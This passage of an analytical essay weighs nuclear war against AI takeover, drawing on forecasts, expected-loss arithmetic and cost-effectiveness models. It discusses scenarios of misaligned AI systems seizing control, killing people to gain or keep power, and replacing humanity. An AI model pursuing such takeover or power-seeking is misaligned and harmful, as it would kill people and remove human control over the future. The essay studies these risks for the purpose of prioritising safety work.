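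Greenblatt estimates a 15% risk of extinction from industrial growth, another 4% from AI systems that want to kill people, and about 5% from AI systems killing people to gain or keep power. Weaker systems might kill more people because human resistance would be a greater threat to them.

One commenter accepted the reasoning but gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AI systems would care even a little. The commenter argued that they would care about real people in the right way only if their training had mostly worked, and in that case they probably would not have taken over. The commenter thought a half-learned concern for humans was more likely to lead the AI systems to create crude simulated people who praised them all day. A participant in the comment thread *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* replied that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill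 everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, and that this sort of kindness may be quite natural, though not guaranteed.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between, because he doubts that people would wait passively, without fighting back, while factories made the planet uninhabitable. This is a reasonable objection to the middle of Greenblatt's range, but it doesn't apply if the AI systems disarmed everyone before the building began.

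These estimates matter most to people who hold a person-affecting view. On Greenblatt's numbers, the average takeover would kill half of today's population, or about four billion people. That is nearly as many as the war would kill, which removes most of the reason to rank the war as worse on that view.

For a total utilitarian, human survival after an AI takeover might hardly matter. If value depends on how many good lives the available resources can support, humans living on a billionth of those resources would preserve about a billionth of the value. Nearly all the value would then depend on how the AI systems use the remaining resources. Greenblatt also expects the future to be much worse after a takeover whether or not people survive.

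### Whether a future run by AI could be valuable

In the 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, separated two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether an AI system deserves moral consideration, so that hurting it would be wrong. The other is whether it would be a good successor, meaning we should be content for it to shape the future in our place. Torturing a tyrant would be wrong because tyrants can suffer, but that is no reason to let one rule.

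Christiano worried that people who sympathize with AI systems would move too quickly from the first question to the second. But he took seriously the idea that some systems with aims different from ours would still be good successors. If researchers could identify such systems, handing control to one might be a fallback in case nobody learned how to build AI that shared human aims.

Some people who fear AI takeover argue that a powerful system whose values differed even slightly from ours would create a nearly worthless future. In the 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that humans also have different values, and that those values might diverge widely if people became very powerful and thought for a long time. If small differences are enough to ruin a future, most futures run by other humans would be nearly worthless too, and humanity would lose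 less in a takeover.

As a total utilitarian who counts only pleasure and suffering, Grilo does not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to outcompete humans. He would be surprised if humans were the most efficient way to produce well-being in the long run, but still considers reducing the near-term risk of extinction from AI a good rule of thumb for getting AI that promotes well-being.

Grilo is probably right that a digital mind might need far less energy than a human brain for a good life, since evolution did not design human brains to be happy. But humans who stayed in control could create such minds themselves. A misaligned system would do so only if its goals happened to favour happy minds, and a system built to win contracts or pass tests might fill the world with machinery that felt nothing. Nobody yet knows which AI systems, if any, can feel pleasure or pain.

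The possibility of a very good AI future can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose that a future run by misaligned AI has a 70% chance of being worthless, a 20% chance of being half as good as a human one, and a 10% chance of being three times as good. Its expected value is then 40% of a human future's, so the takeover destroys 60% of the value. If the best case were ten times as good, the expected value would rise to 110%, and a total utilitarian would have to call the takeover an improvement.

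A total utilitarian therefore can't rank the two cases without judging what misaligned AI systems would value. In the million-year example, an AI future would have to be at least 99.94% as good as a human one for the war to be worse. People who hold a person-affecting view can largely ignore this question, because happy AI systems that do not yet exist would not compensate the humans they replaced.

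## How likely each outcome is

People who think a takeover would be the graver danger often concede that nuclear war is likelier. Whether they should concede it depends on what they count as a nuclear war, because forecasters have put numbers on four different events:

- any use of a nuclear weapon in war;
- a great-power nuclear war;
- extinction or permanent collapse caused by nuclear war;
- an AI takeover, or extinction caused by AI.

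A single warhead exploded over a military base would count as the first event without coming close to the second.

### Nuclear forecasts

The Metaculus forecast that Grilo used, from early 2024, gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack before 2050. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts had given the same median for the period to 2047, according to Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

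Most such attacks would probably stay small. Metaculus gives an 11% chance that a nuclear war would involve more than 1,000 detonations, which, combined with the 29%, implies about a 3% chance of a war that large before 2050. The chance of more than 100 detonations comes to about 11%, but India and Pakistan could fight a war of that size by themselves.

In a 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

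This event also includes nuclear wars that aren't between great powers. The experts typically attribute 20% to 25% of the risk to a conflict between Russia and NATO and 10% to 15% to one between China and the United States. If those two conflicts account for about a third of the 5% figure, the chance that a great-power nuclear war kills that many people by 2045 is about 1.7%.

The median expert's estimate would roughly triple if fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people, and roughly double if China invaded Taiwan. The experts considered the invasion the more likely of the two, with a 25% chance by 2030.

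The best source for comparing nuclear war with AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about both dangers, using the same definitions. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. For nuclear catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 4% and the nuclear experts' was 8%. For nuclear extinction, the superforecasters' median was 0.074% and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%. The two groups disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The Institute suggests this may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter more than about the chance of war.

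The tournament's definition of catastrophe would exclude some great-power wars. Even in the largest Rutgers–Colorado case, direct deaths total 360 million, less than 5% of today's population, so a war followed by a mild nuclear winter might not qualify.

*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting project, asked forecasters more directly about full-scale nuclear war. They gave a 0.35% chance that one would begin that year, and thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. If the annual risk stayed at 0.35% from 2027 to 2100, the chance of such a war over that period would be about 23%.

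### AI forecasts

In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, his term for misaligned AI. He explained the second figure in *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future.

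Ord's nuclear figure leaves out much of the risk from great-power war. He also estimated that such wars effectively add more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war alone.

In a 2024 update, Ord said that nuclear risk had gone up and that the picture for AI was mixed. He gave no new estimates because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much. His nuclear worries included the war in Ukraine, the coming end of New START, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. On AI, he welcomed governments' new interest in the danger but feared the race between the largest technology companies. He also noted that language models were not inherently agents that act on the world, although people could probably make them so. Companies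 have since done this, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Most of the tournament's AI figures were lower than Ord's 10%. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.1%, and the AI experts' was 12%. Their medians for extinction were 0.38% and 3%. The Lancet Commission was still using the extinction figures in October 2026.

Some AI researchers now give much higher probabilities for much shorter periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Anderson reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes other than a takeover.

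Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Without a number, it is hard to tell how likely he thinks a takeover is. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean a probability anywhere from 20% to 80%.

| Event | Who and when | Period | Estimate |
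|---|---|---|---|
| **Any nuclear use** | | | |
| Nuclear weapon exploded in war | Metaculus, 2024 | Before 2050 | 29% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | By 2047 | 29% |
| One nuclear attack kills over 1,000 people | Tournament, 2022 | By 2030 | Superforecasters 4%, experts 4.5% |
| **Great-power nuclear war, or the nearest event** | | | |
| Full-scale nuclear war | *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022 | During 2022 | 0.35% |
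| More than 1,000 detonations | Calculated from Metaculus, 2024 | Before 2050 | About 3% |
| Over 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, 2024 | By 2045 | Superforecasters 1%, experts 5% |
| Over 10% of humanity killed | Tournament, 2022 | By 2100 | Superforecasters 4%, experts 8% |
| **Extinction or permanent collapse through nuclear war** | | | |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 100 years | 0.1% |
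| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament, 2022 | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.074%, experts 0.55% |
| **AI takeover, or extinction through AI** | | | |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 100 years | 10% |
| Over 10% of humanity killed | Tournament, 2022 | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, experts 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament, 2022 | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |
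| Everyone killed | Hubinger, 2026 | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Takeover | Christiano, 2026 | 3 years | "High risk" |

### After New START

Every nuclear forecast in the table was made before New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

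The six months produced no new agreement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state media report *Гатилов* (Мамров, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that by August there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

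On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Russia had also endorsed in January 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. It was more encouraging that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control.

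The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of them were available for use, roughly 130 more than Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) gives for a year earlier. The total has generally fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones. SIPRI expects that trend to reverse. It estimates that China has about 620 warheads, while the National Academies committee assumed about 500.

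Of the usable warheads, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The other 5,700 or so were in storage, so countries could quickly deploy more without building new ones. SIPRI expects Russia to put more warheads on each missile, and says the United States could load more onto its existing launchers.

Larger deployments probably affect the size of a war more than its likelihood. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, more worried participants mentioned the weakening of arms control. But growth in existing arsenals raised forecasts only modestly, and a summit between rival powers would not have changed the median participant's forecast. Judging by these results, the events of 2026 are a reason to raise estimates of the chance of war slightly and to expect more destruction if war comes.

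### What the historical record can show

Nuclear attacks have occurred in only one war, in 1945, and a great-power nuclear war has never happened. Tournament participants disagreed on how to turn this record into a base rate, or how often something has happened in the past. Most counted zero catastrophes, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that this choice could change the final estimate tenfold or more.

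Some participants used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut: if an event has not occurred in *n* years, its yearly probability is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. At least two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, so for great-power nuclear war *n* is 77 and the limit is about 3.9% per year.

That limit allows a wide range of yearly chances of war. If the yearly chance is *r*, the probability of 77 years without a war is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷.

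| Yearly chance of war | Chance of no war from 1949 to 2026 | Chance of war from 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 52% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 95% |

An annual war risk of 0.1% makes the long peace only about twice as likely as a risk of 1% does. The long peace is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two rates, even though a war this century is unlikely at the lower rate and slightly more likely than not at the higher one. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year.

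Near misses could add information, but forecasters have to decide what counts as one and how close it came. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. One forecaster might treat this as a narrow escape, and another as evidence that nuclear-armed states can keep a conflict from escalating.

AI takeover has no useful base rate. The absence of a takeover in the 20th century is uninformative because no machine then could have attempted one. Even a few safe years with more capable systems would be weak evidence about the safety of systems more capable still. Forecasters have to rely on arguments about how AI will develop and whether people can control it, and informed people reach very different estimates from those arguments.

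### Who makes the forecasts

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their professions. According to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which quotes the report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The nuclear estimates for 2100 come from 13 nuclear experts, and the experts' 4.5% estimate for a nuclear attack by 2030 comes from only four.

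Researchers who volunteer an estimate are an even more self-selected group. Hubinger, for example, studies how to keep AI systems under control, and people who think the danger is small have less reason to choose that career. These researchers' knowledge of the systems gives their estimates some weight, but they can't be treated as the estimates of the whole profession.

Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the difference would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about such probabilities, but nobody in the discussion knew how much smaller.

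Accuracy so far does not show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

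The tournament's AI forecasts are also old. Participants last changed them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. AI agents can now break into company networks, so the superforecasters' AI forecasts should be given less weight than their nuclear ones.

### Which is likelier

The superforecasters in the tournament considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% and 2.1%, which supports the common claim that war is more likely. Nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, while AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe higher, at 12%. Because these two estimates came from different groups, the gap may reflect differences between the professions. Neither comparison includes an AI takeover that left most people alive, which would raise the total for AI.

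In 2026, worried AI researchers gave estimates that contradict the claim. A 0.35% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war comes to 3.4% over ten years, about a third of Hubinger's minimum estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone in that time. Over three years, the chance of nuclear war is about 1%, and few people would call a 1% chance of takeover a "high risk".

The danger from AI may be concentrated in the years around the arrival of AGI, so it would be a mistake to extend Hubinger's figure in the same way. A 10% chance in every decade would add up to 65% in a century. But if nearly all of the danger lies in the next ten years, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for a decade could be close to Ord's 10% for a century.

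Ord's published figures do not show which event is more likely, because his 1 in 1,000 is the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, rather than the chance of war itself. If 1% of great-power nuclear wars caused such a catastrophe, the chance of war would be 10%, the same as his figure for AI. If the share were smaller, the chance of war would be higher.

Williams and colleagues, Metaculus and the Ukraine forecasters gave only nuclear probabilities, so which outcome looks more likely depends on the AI estimate used for comparison. Grilo, whose model also gave nuclear war a tiny chance of causing extinction, guessed that AI had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of doing so. That makes about 0.03% by 2050, roughly a hundredth of the 3% chance of a nuclear war with more than 1,000 detonations. By Hubinger's estimate, AI takeover is more likely than a nuclear war of that size.

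The claim that war is likelier is much easier to defend if it covers any use of nuclear weapons. The 29% chance of that before 2050 is higher than every numerical AI estimate in the table, although Hubinger gave only a minimum and for a much shorter period. This may be why people find it obvious that war is likelier, but the chance of a single nuclear attack is a poor guide to the chance of a great-power nuclear war.

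Every source that covers both dangers rates extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from nuclear war. The superforecasters and the experts each put it at roughly five times as likely. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that about 2% to 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% to 25% of AI catastrophes. These ratios are approximate because the median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe may come from different people.

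## Whether a higher chance of war outweighs its lower permanence

The fifth premise is that war is not so much more likely than takeover that its likelihood outweighs its being easier to recover from. Testing this takes only multiplication, but people who use different numbers in the same formula can get opposite answers.

### When war is the larger loss

For either event,

expected long-run loss = probability × permanence × share of value lost.

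Call the product of the last two factors *L*. It is the fraction of the future's expected value that people should expect to lose for good if the event happens. War is the larger loss only if

probability of war / probability of takeover > *L* for takeover / *L* for war.

If *L* is 1 for takeover and 0.02 for war, for example, war has to be more than 50 times as likely.

War can be the smaller expected loss even if it is certain to happen. Its expected loss would then equal *L* for war, so it would outweigh a takeover with an expected loss of 10% only if *L* for war were above 0.1. In the earlier chain of probabilities, a collapse destroyed about 11% of the future's expected value. If half of great-power nuclear wars caused such a collapse and the rest did no lasting harm, *L* for war would be about 0.055. On these figures, even a certain war would be a smaller expected loss than the takeover.

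The 2022 tournament forecasts set a high bar for war too. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about 1.9 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, so war would be the larger loss only if its *L* were more than about half of takeover's. The experts thought the AI catastrophe likelier, so on their figures *L* would have to be higher for war than for takeover. (These catastrophes match great-power war and takeover only roughly.)

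Grilo's estimate for AI, by contrast, is so low that a war with more than 1,000 detonations is about 100 times as likely as extinction through AI. With that ratio and an *L* of 0.02 for war, the expected loss from war would be twice that from AI. Grilo would not accept this result, because he thinks *L* for war is far smaller.

The next three cases use made-up numbers to show how the ranking can change.

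| War: probability × *L* | Takeover: probability × *L* | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% × 0.02 = 0.1% | 10% × 1 = 10% | Takeover, by 100 times |
| 30% × 0.05 = 1.5% | 3% × 0.5 = 1.5% | Equal |
| 5% × 0.1 = 0.5% | 0.4% × 1 = 0.4% | War, by a quarter |

The first row might represent someone who expects survivors to rebuild and takes the warnings of AI researchers seriously. In the second row, war is ten times as likely as takeover, and a future run by AI systems keeps half of its value. The third row would suit someone who doubts that AI systems could take control but worries that the victor of a war would establish a permanent tyranny. Raising the chance of takeover from 0.4% to 0.6% would reverse the ranking in the third row.

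### Averaging over disagreement

Few people can be sure which row describes the world. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to the view that *L* for war is 0.001 and 10% weight to the view that it is 0.2. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

or about 0.021. That is 21 times the optimists' figure, although the optimists have nine-tenths of the weight. The pessimists supply 96% of the total. If the optimists found new evidence and lowered their figure to zero, the average would fall only to 0.02.

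The ordinary average is the right one for a decision about expected loss, rather than the geometric mean, which Grilo used to combine his extinction estimates and which would give about 0.0017 with the same weights. If the pessimists are right one time in ten, people will lose a fifth of the future in those cases, and the nine cases in which little happens do not reduce that loss.

Averaging raises the figure for takeover as well. Someone who gives equal weight to a 0.1% chance and a 20% chance should use about 10%. They should also multiply the factors within each view before averaging, because people who think takeover is likely may also think it would destroy more. If the probability is 20% and *L* is 1 on one view, and 1% and 0.2 on the other, the average expected loss is 10.1%. Multiplying the average probability by the average *L* gives only 6.3%.

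The weight given to the pessimists therefore needs a good defence. Reducing it from 10% to 1% in the war example cuts the average from 0.021 to 0.003. Alarming theories are easy to invent, and one should not get 10% of the weight just because nobody has disproved it.

### A future that may already be lost

The simple formula treats each danger as if the other did not exist. Suppose a secure future is worth 100 points and misaligned AI has a 40% chance of destroying all of it, so the future's expected value is 60 points. A war with an *L* of 0.1 would then destroy 6 points, rather than the 10 given by the simple formula. If the chance of takeover were 90%, the same war would destroy only 1 point.

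The correction is much smaller in the other direction. A 5% chance of that war lowers the expected value of the future by 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% for a takeover to destroy. So allowing for the overlap usually makes war look less important relative to takeover.

It also means that progress on one danger makes work on the other more valuable. If researchers reduced the chance of takeover from 90% to 10%, preventing the war would save 9 percentage points instead of 1.

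### When one event leads to the other

War and takeover can also affect each other's chances. Suppose a war has an *L* of 0.02 from collapse alone, and the victor's rush to build AGI raises the chance of a later takeover from 10% to 15%. The war's total *L* is then about 0.07, most of it from the added risk of takeover.

If the war instead lowered the chance of takeover to 6%, perhaps by destroying chip factories and giving researchers more time, the formula would give a small long-run gain. But billions of people would still have died, and the delay would produce that gain only if it lowered the danger permanently.

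AI could also cause a nuclear war without taking over. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could do so by speeding up escalation, amplifying people's blind spots and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that AI nearly caused a real doomsday, and criticizes the technology industry for being too preoccupied with imagined ones to notice.

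A war that started this way would be classed as war, because people could still correct or remove the AI systems afterwards. If misaligned systems started a war to seize control and succeeded, the war would be classed as part of a takeover. Adding its long-run loss to both totals would count that loss twice.

Safety measures can change permanence too, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe that people could recover from and a 2% chance of a permanent one. Permanence is then 20% (2% out of a total of 10%). If a safeguard reduces the recoverable risk to 2% and the permanent risk to 1.5%, permanence rises to 43%, even though both kinds of catastrophe have become less likely. A rise in permanence is bad only if the chance of permanent loss has also risen.

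### The size of a danger and the next dollar

Extra money may do more good when spent on the risk with the smaller expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is 10% from takeover and 0.5% from war. If another billion dollars could reduce either the takeover figure to 9.9% or the war figure to 0.25%, spending it on preventing war would do two and a half times as much good.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried to make this comparison with realistic numbers in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, which compares preparing resilient foods with AGI safety research. They ran two versions of a computer model that drew 32,000 sets of inputs from ranges of plausible values. One version relied partly on a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and the other used Sandberg's own judgements.

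| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war between Russia and the United States | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-run potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Part of that loss that preparing resilient foods would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the preparations | $80 million | $40 million |

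Both versions used the same model of AGI safety, which put the average expected loss from AI over the next century at about 5%. Under its assumptions, about 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and doubling all their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. Another researcher would cost about $6 million over a career and attract others to the field. With these averages, each additional researcher would prevent roughly one in 5,000 of the bad outcomes.

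The model then compared money for resilient foods with further money for AGI safety, on top of an expected $3 billion.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey: times as cost-effective as AGI safety | Survey: confidence that foods are better | Sandberg: times as cost-effective | Sandberg: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average of the first $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
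| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The ratios fall because the researchers assumed that early projects do the most good. By their count, people had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing resilient foods for a catastrophe. They had to set three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, to pessimistic values at once to make AGI safety the better use of the next dollar.

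Denkenberger and colleagues describe AGI as the more important danger, but only Sandberg's inputs clearly support that. Sandberg's 0.5% yearly chance of war comes to about 39% over a century, and multiplying that by 7% gives an expected loss of 2.8%, about half the loss from AI. The survey's inputs imply the opposite. Its 0.6% yearly chance comes to 26% over only 50 years, and multiplying that by 42% gives an expected loss of 11%, twice the loss from AI.

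It is a weak example, though. Only eight of the 32 researchers replied. Four had ties to ALLFED, and two of the eight were authors of the paper. The 42% figure also covers much more than a failure to rebuild, because the survey question included the chance that a war would lead to worse values in AGI.

The model's case for the foods also includes smaller disasters that suddenly cut the world's harvest by about 10%, such as a volcanic eruption or a regional nuclear war. In the survey version, preparing for these did about as much long-run good per dollar as preparing for a full-scale war. Sandberg's inputs made it about a hundred times less valuable.

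### Objections to the comparison

Economists usually object that such a model does not discount the future. In *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, a review for the research evaluation group The Unjournal, Bates (2023) thought most economics editors would reject a paper that left out discount rates. Bates also found it absurd, at first sight, that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. People would still have to spread the knowledge, find the raw materials and distribute the food after the bombs fell.

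Bates also objected that the paper never compares resilient foods with doing nothing. A mediocre project can look excellent beside a very poor one, so the ratios might reflect a weak model of AGI safety more than the value of the foods.

Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They answered the last objection with an absolute estimate that each dollar would preserve about two ten-billionths of humanity's long-run potential, or about 2% for $100 million. They calculated that this was about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the least valuable project Open Philanthropy was willing to fund. Such an extreme result makes it more likely that one of the inputs is badly wrong.

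Changes since 2022 also weaken the result. The researchers expected AGI to end the usefulness of the preparations, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If AGI arrives in ten years, the preparations lose half their useful life in the survey version and about seven-eighths in Sandberg's. If we also raise the expected loss from AI from about 5% to Ord's 10%, a rough adjustment makes the 100-millionth dollar for resilient foods about 1.6 times as cost-effective as AGI safety in the survey version, but only about 0.3 times in Sandberg's. The next dollar would still be more cost-effective if spent on resilient foods, by factors of about 110 in the survey version and 7 in Sandberg's.

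The model treats war and AGI as unrelated. In their reply to the evaluations, Denkenberger and colleagues listed connections they had left out, such as AI in nuclear command systems, the destruction of chip factories, and pressure to use more autonomous systems after a nuclear exchange. Nobody knows whether including these would favour resilient foods or AGI safety.

They said they wanted to attract money to resilient foods without taking it from AGI safety. A companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, concludes that AGI safety is more important overall and deserves more money in total, but also recommends substantial spending now on ways to survive a loss of industry.

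Counting only people alive today, the 2022 paper estimated that saving a life through AGI safety costs between $16 and $12,000. An earlier study it cites estimated that saving a life by preparing for the smaller food disasters costs between 20 cents and $400. Both ranges are extremely wide, but neither depends on the value of people who might live a million years from now.

### Grilo's ranking by spending

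Grilo reached nearly the opposite conclusion by dividing each extinction risk by the money people already spend to reduce it. He estimated that the extinction risk from AI is about 1.7 million times that from nuclear war, and that the world spends about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk and $114 million on AI safety research. By his figures, AI therefore has about 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar spent.

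Grilo thought the true advantage of AI projects over nuclear projects was much smaller than a factor of 60 million, partly because preventing a nuclear war has other benefits. But he thought even the best nuclear projects could not close the gap, and argued that people should judge them mainly by the lives they would save in the near future.

Most of the gap comes from his very low estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction. If we replace it with the superforecasters' 1 in 280,000 per year and keep his 1 in 100,000 for AI, the danger from AI is only 2.8 times as large as the danger from nuclear war, and the ratio falls from 60 million to about 100.

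The spending figures are doubtful too. The $4 billion comes from a range of $1 billion to $10 billion, which one commenter called a wild guess. The commenter said philanthropists spent only about $30 million a year on nuclear risk, and that government money was no substitute because governments can't pay people to lobby them. Grilo replied that when a problem already gets a lot of money, whatever the source, people have probably funded the best opportunities.

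Both have a point, but the choice greatly affects the result. With the superforecasters' nuclear estimate and nuclear spending of $30 million instead of $4 billion, AI has about 0.7 times as much risk per dollar as nuclear war. Even this understates AI's relative risk per dollar, because Grilo's $114 million for AI includes money from companies and the US government.

Grilo also doubted that resilient foods were the best way to reduce the harm from nuclear war. He cited estimates by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals was 5,250 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, compared with 14 times for a pilot study of a resilient food. He expected the first figure to fall by about 99% on closer study, which would still leave lobbying nearly four times as cost-effective as the pilot study.

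Grilo and Denkenberger mainly disagree about *L*. In Grilo's detailed calculation, a nuclear war has about a 1 in 24 million chance of causing extinction, and he expected recovery from anything less to be extremely likely. In Denkenberger's model, the average long-run loss is 7% or 42%. Better spending figures could not settle a disagreement that large.

### Risking a war to prevent a takeover

If a takeover would be much worse than a war, one might conclude that governments should accept some risk of war to prevent a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in a March 2023 essay in TIME. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. The forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes the most disputed passage, which says countries should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted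 nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Someone later asked Yudkowsky online how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population, in close contact and with a sustainable food supply, so that humanity would still have a chance of reaching the stars. He deleted the answer because he worried that some readers would think he was advocating a nuclear first strike.

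The inequality gives the largest increase in the chance of war that a ban could justify:

largest increase = fall in the chance of takeover × *L* for takeover / *L* for war.

Suppose a ban would halve the chance of takeover, and *L* is 1 for takeover and 0.1 for war. Suppose also that a war would kill five billion people and a takeover four billion, which is Greenblatt's average. The limit then depends heavily on whether a person counts the long-run loss or only the deaths.

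| Chance of takeover without a ban | Fall if the ban halves it | Largest justified rise in the chance of war, counting long-run loss | Counting only deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 50 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 25 points | Even certain war would be justified | 20 points |

One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, who put the danger at about 1%, made the same point by saying that almost everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged at that probability but support them at 50%. Another reader replied that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify several decades of safety research. That is a good argument for research, but it does not extend as easily to proposals that risk a war that could kill billions of people.

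Yudkowsky was close to certain that everyone would die without a ban, so his conclusion follows easily from his premises. His critics mostly reject that certainty, pointing out that nobody has a well-tested theory of how hard it is to control AI systems and that informed people disagree widely. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his own policy would cause a nuclear war. Both dangers are hypothetical, but it is much easier to predict how a nuclear power might respond to an attack on its territory.

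Yudkowsky's defenders compare the policy with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers already threaten mass death to stop their enemies from winning, and hope the threat is enough. And an airstrike on one data centre would create only a risk of nuclear war. But deterrence works best when both sides can recognize a violation. A training run is much harder to detect than a missile launch, and a government that thought its AI was safe might see the strike as an unprovoked attack.

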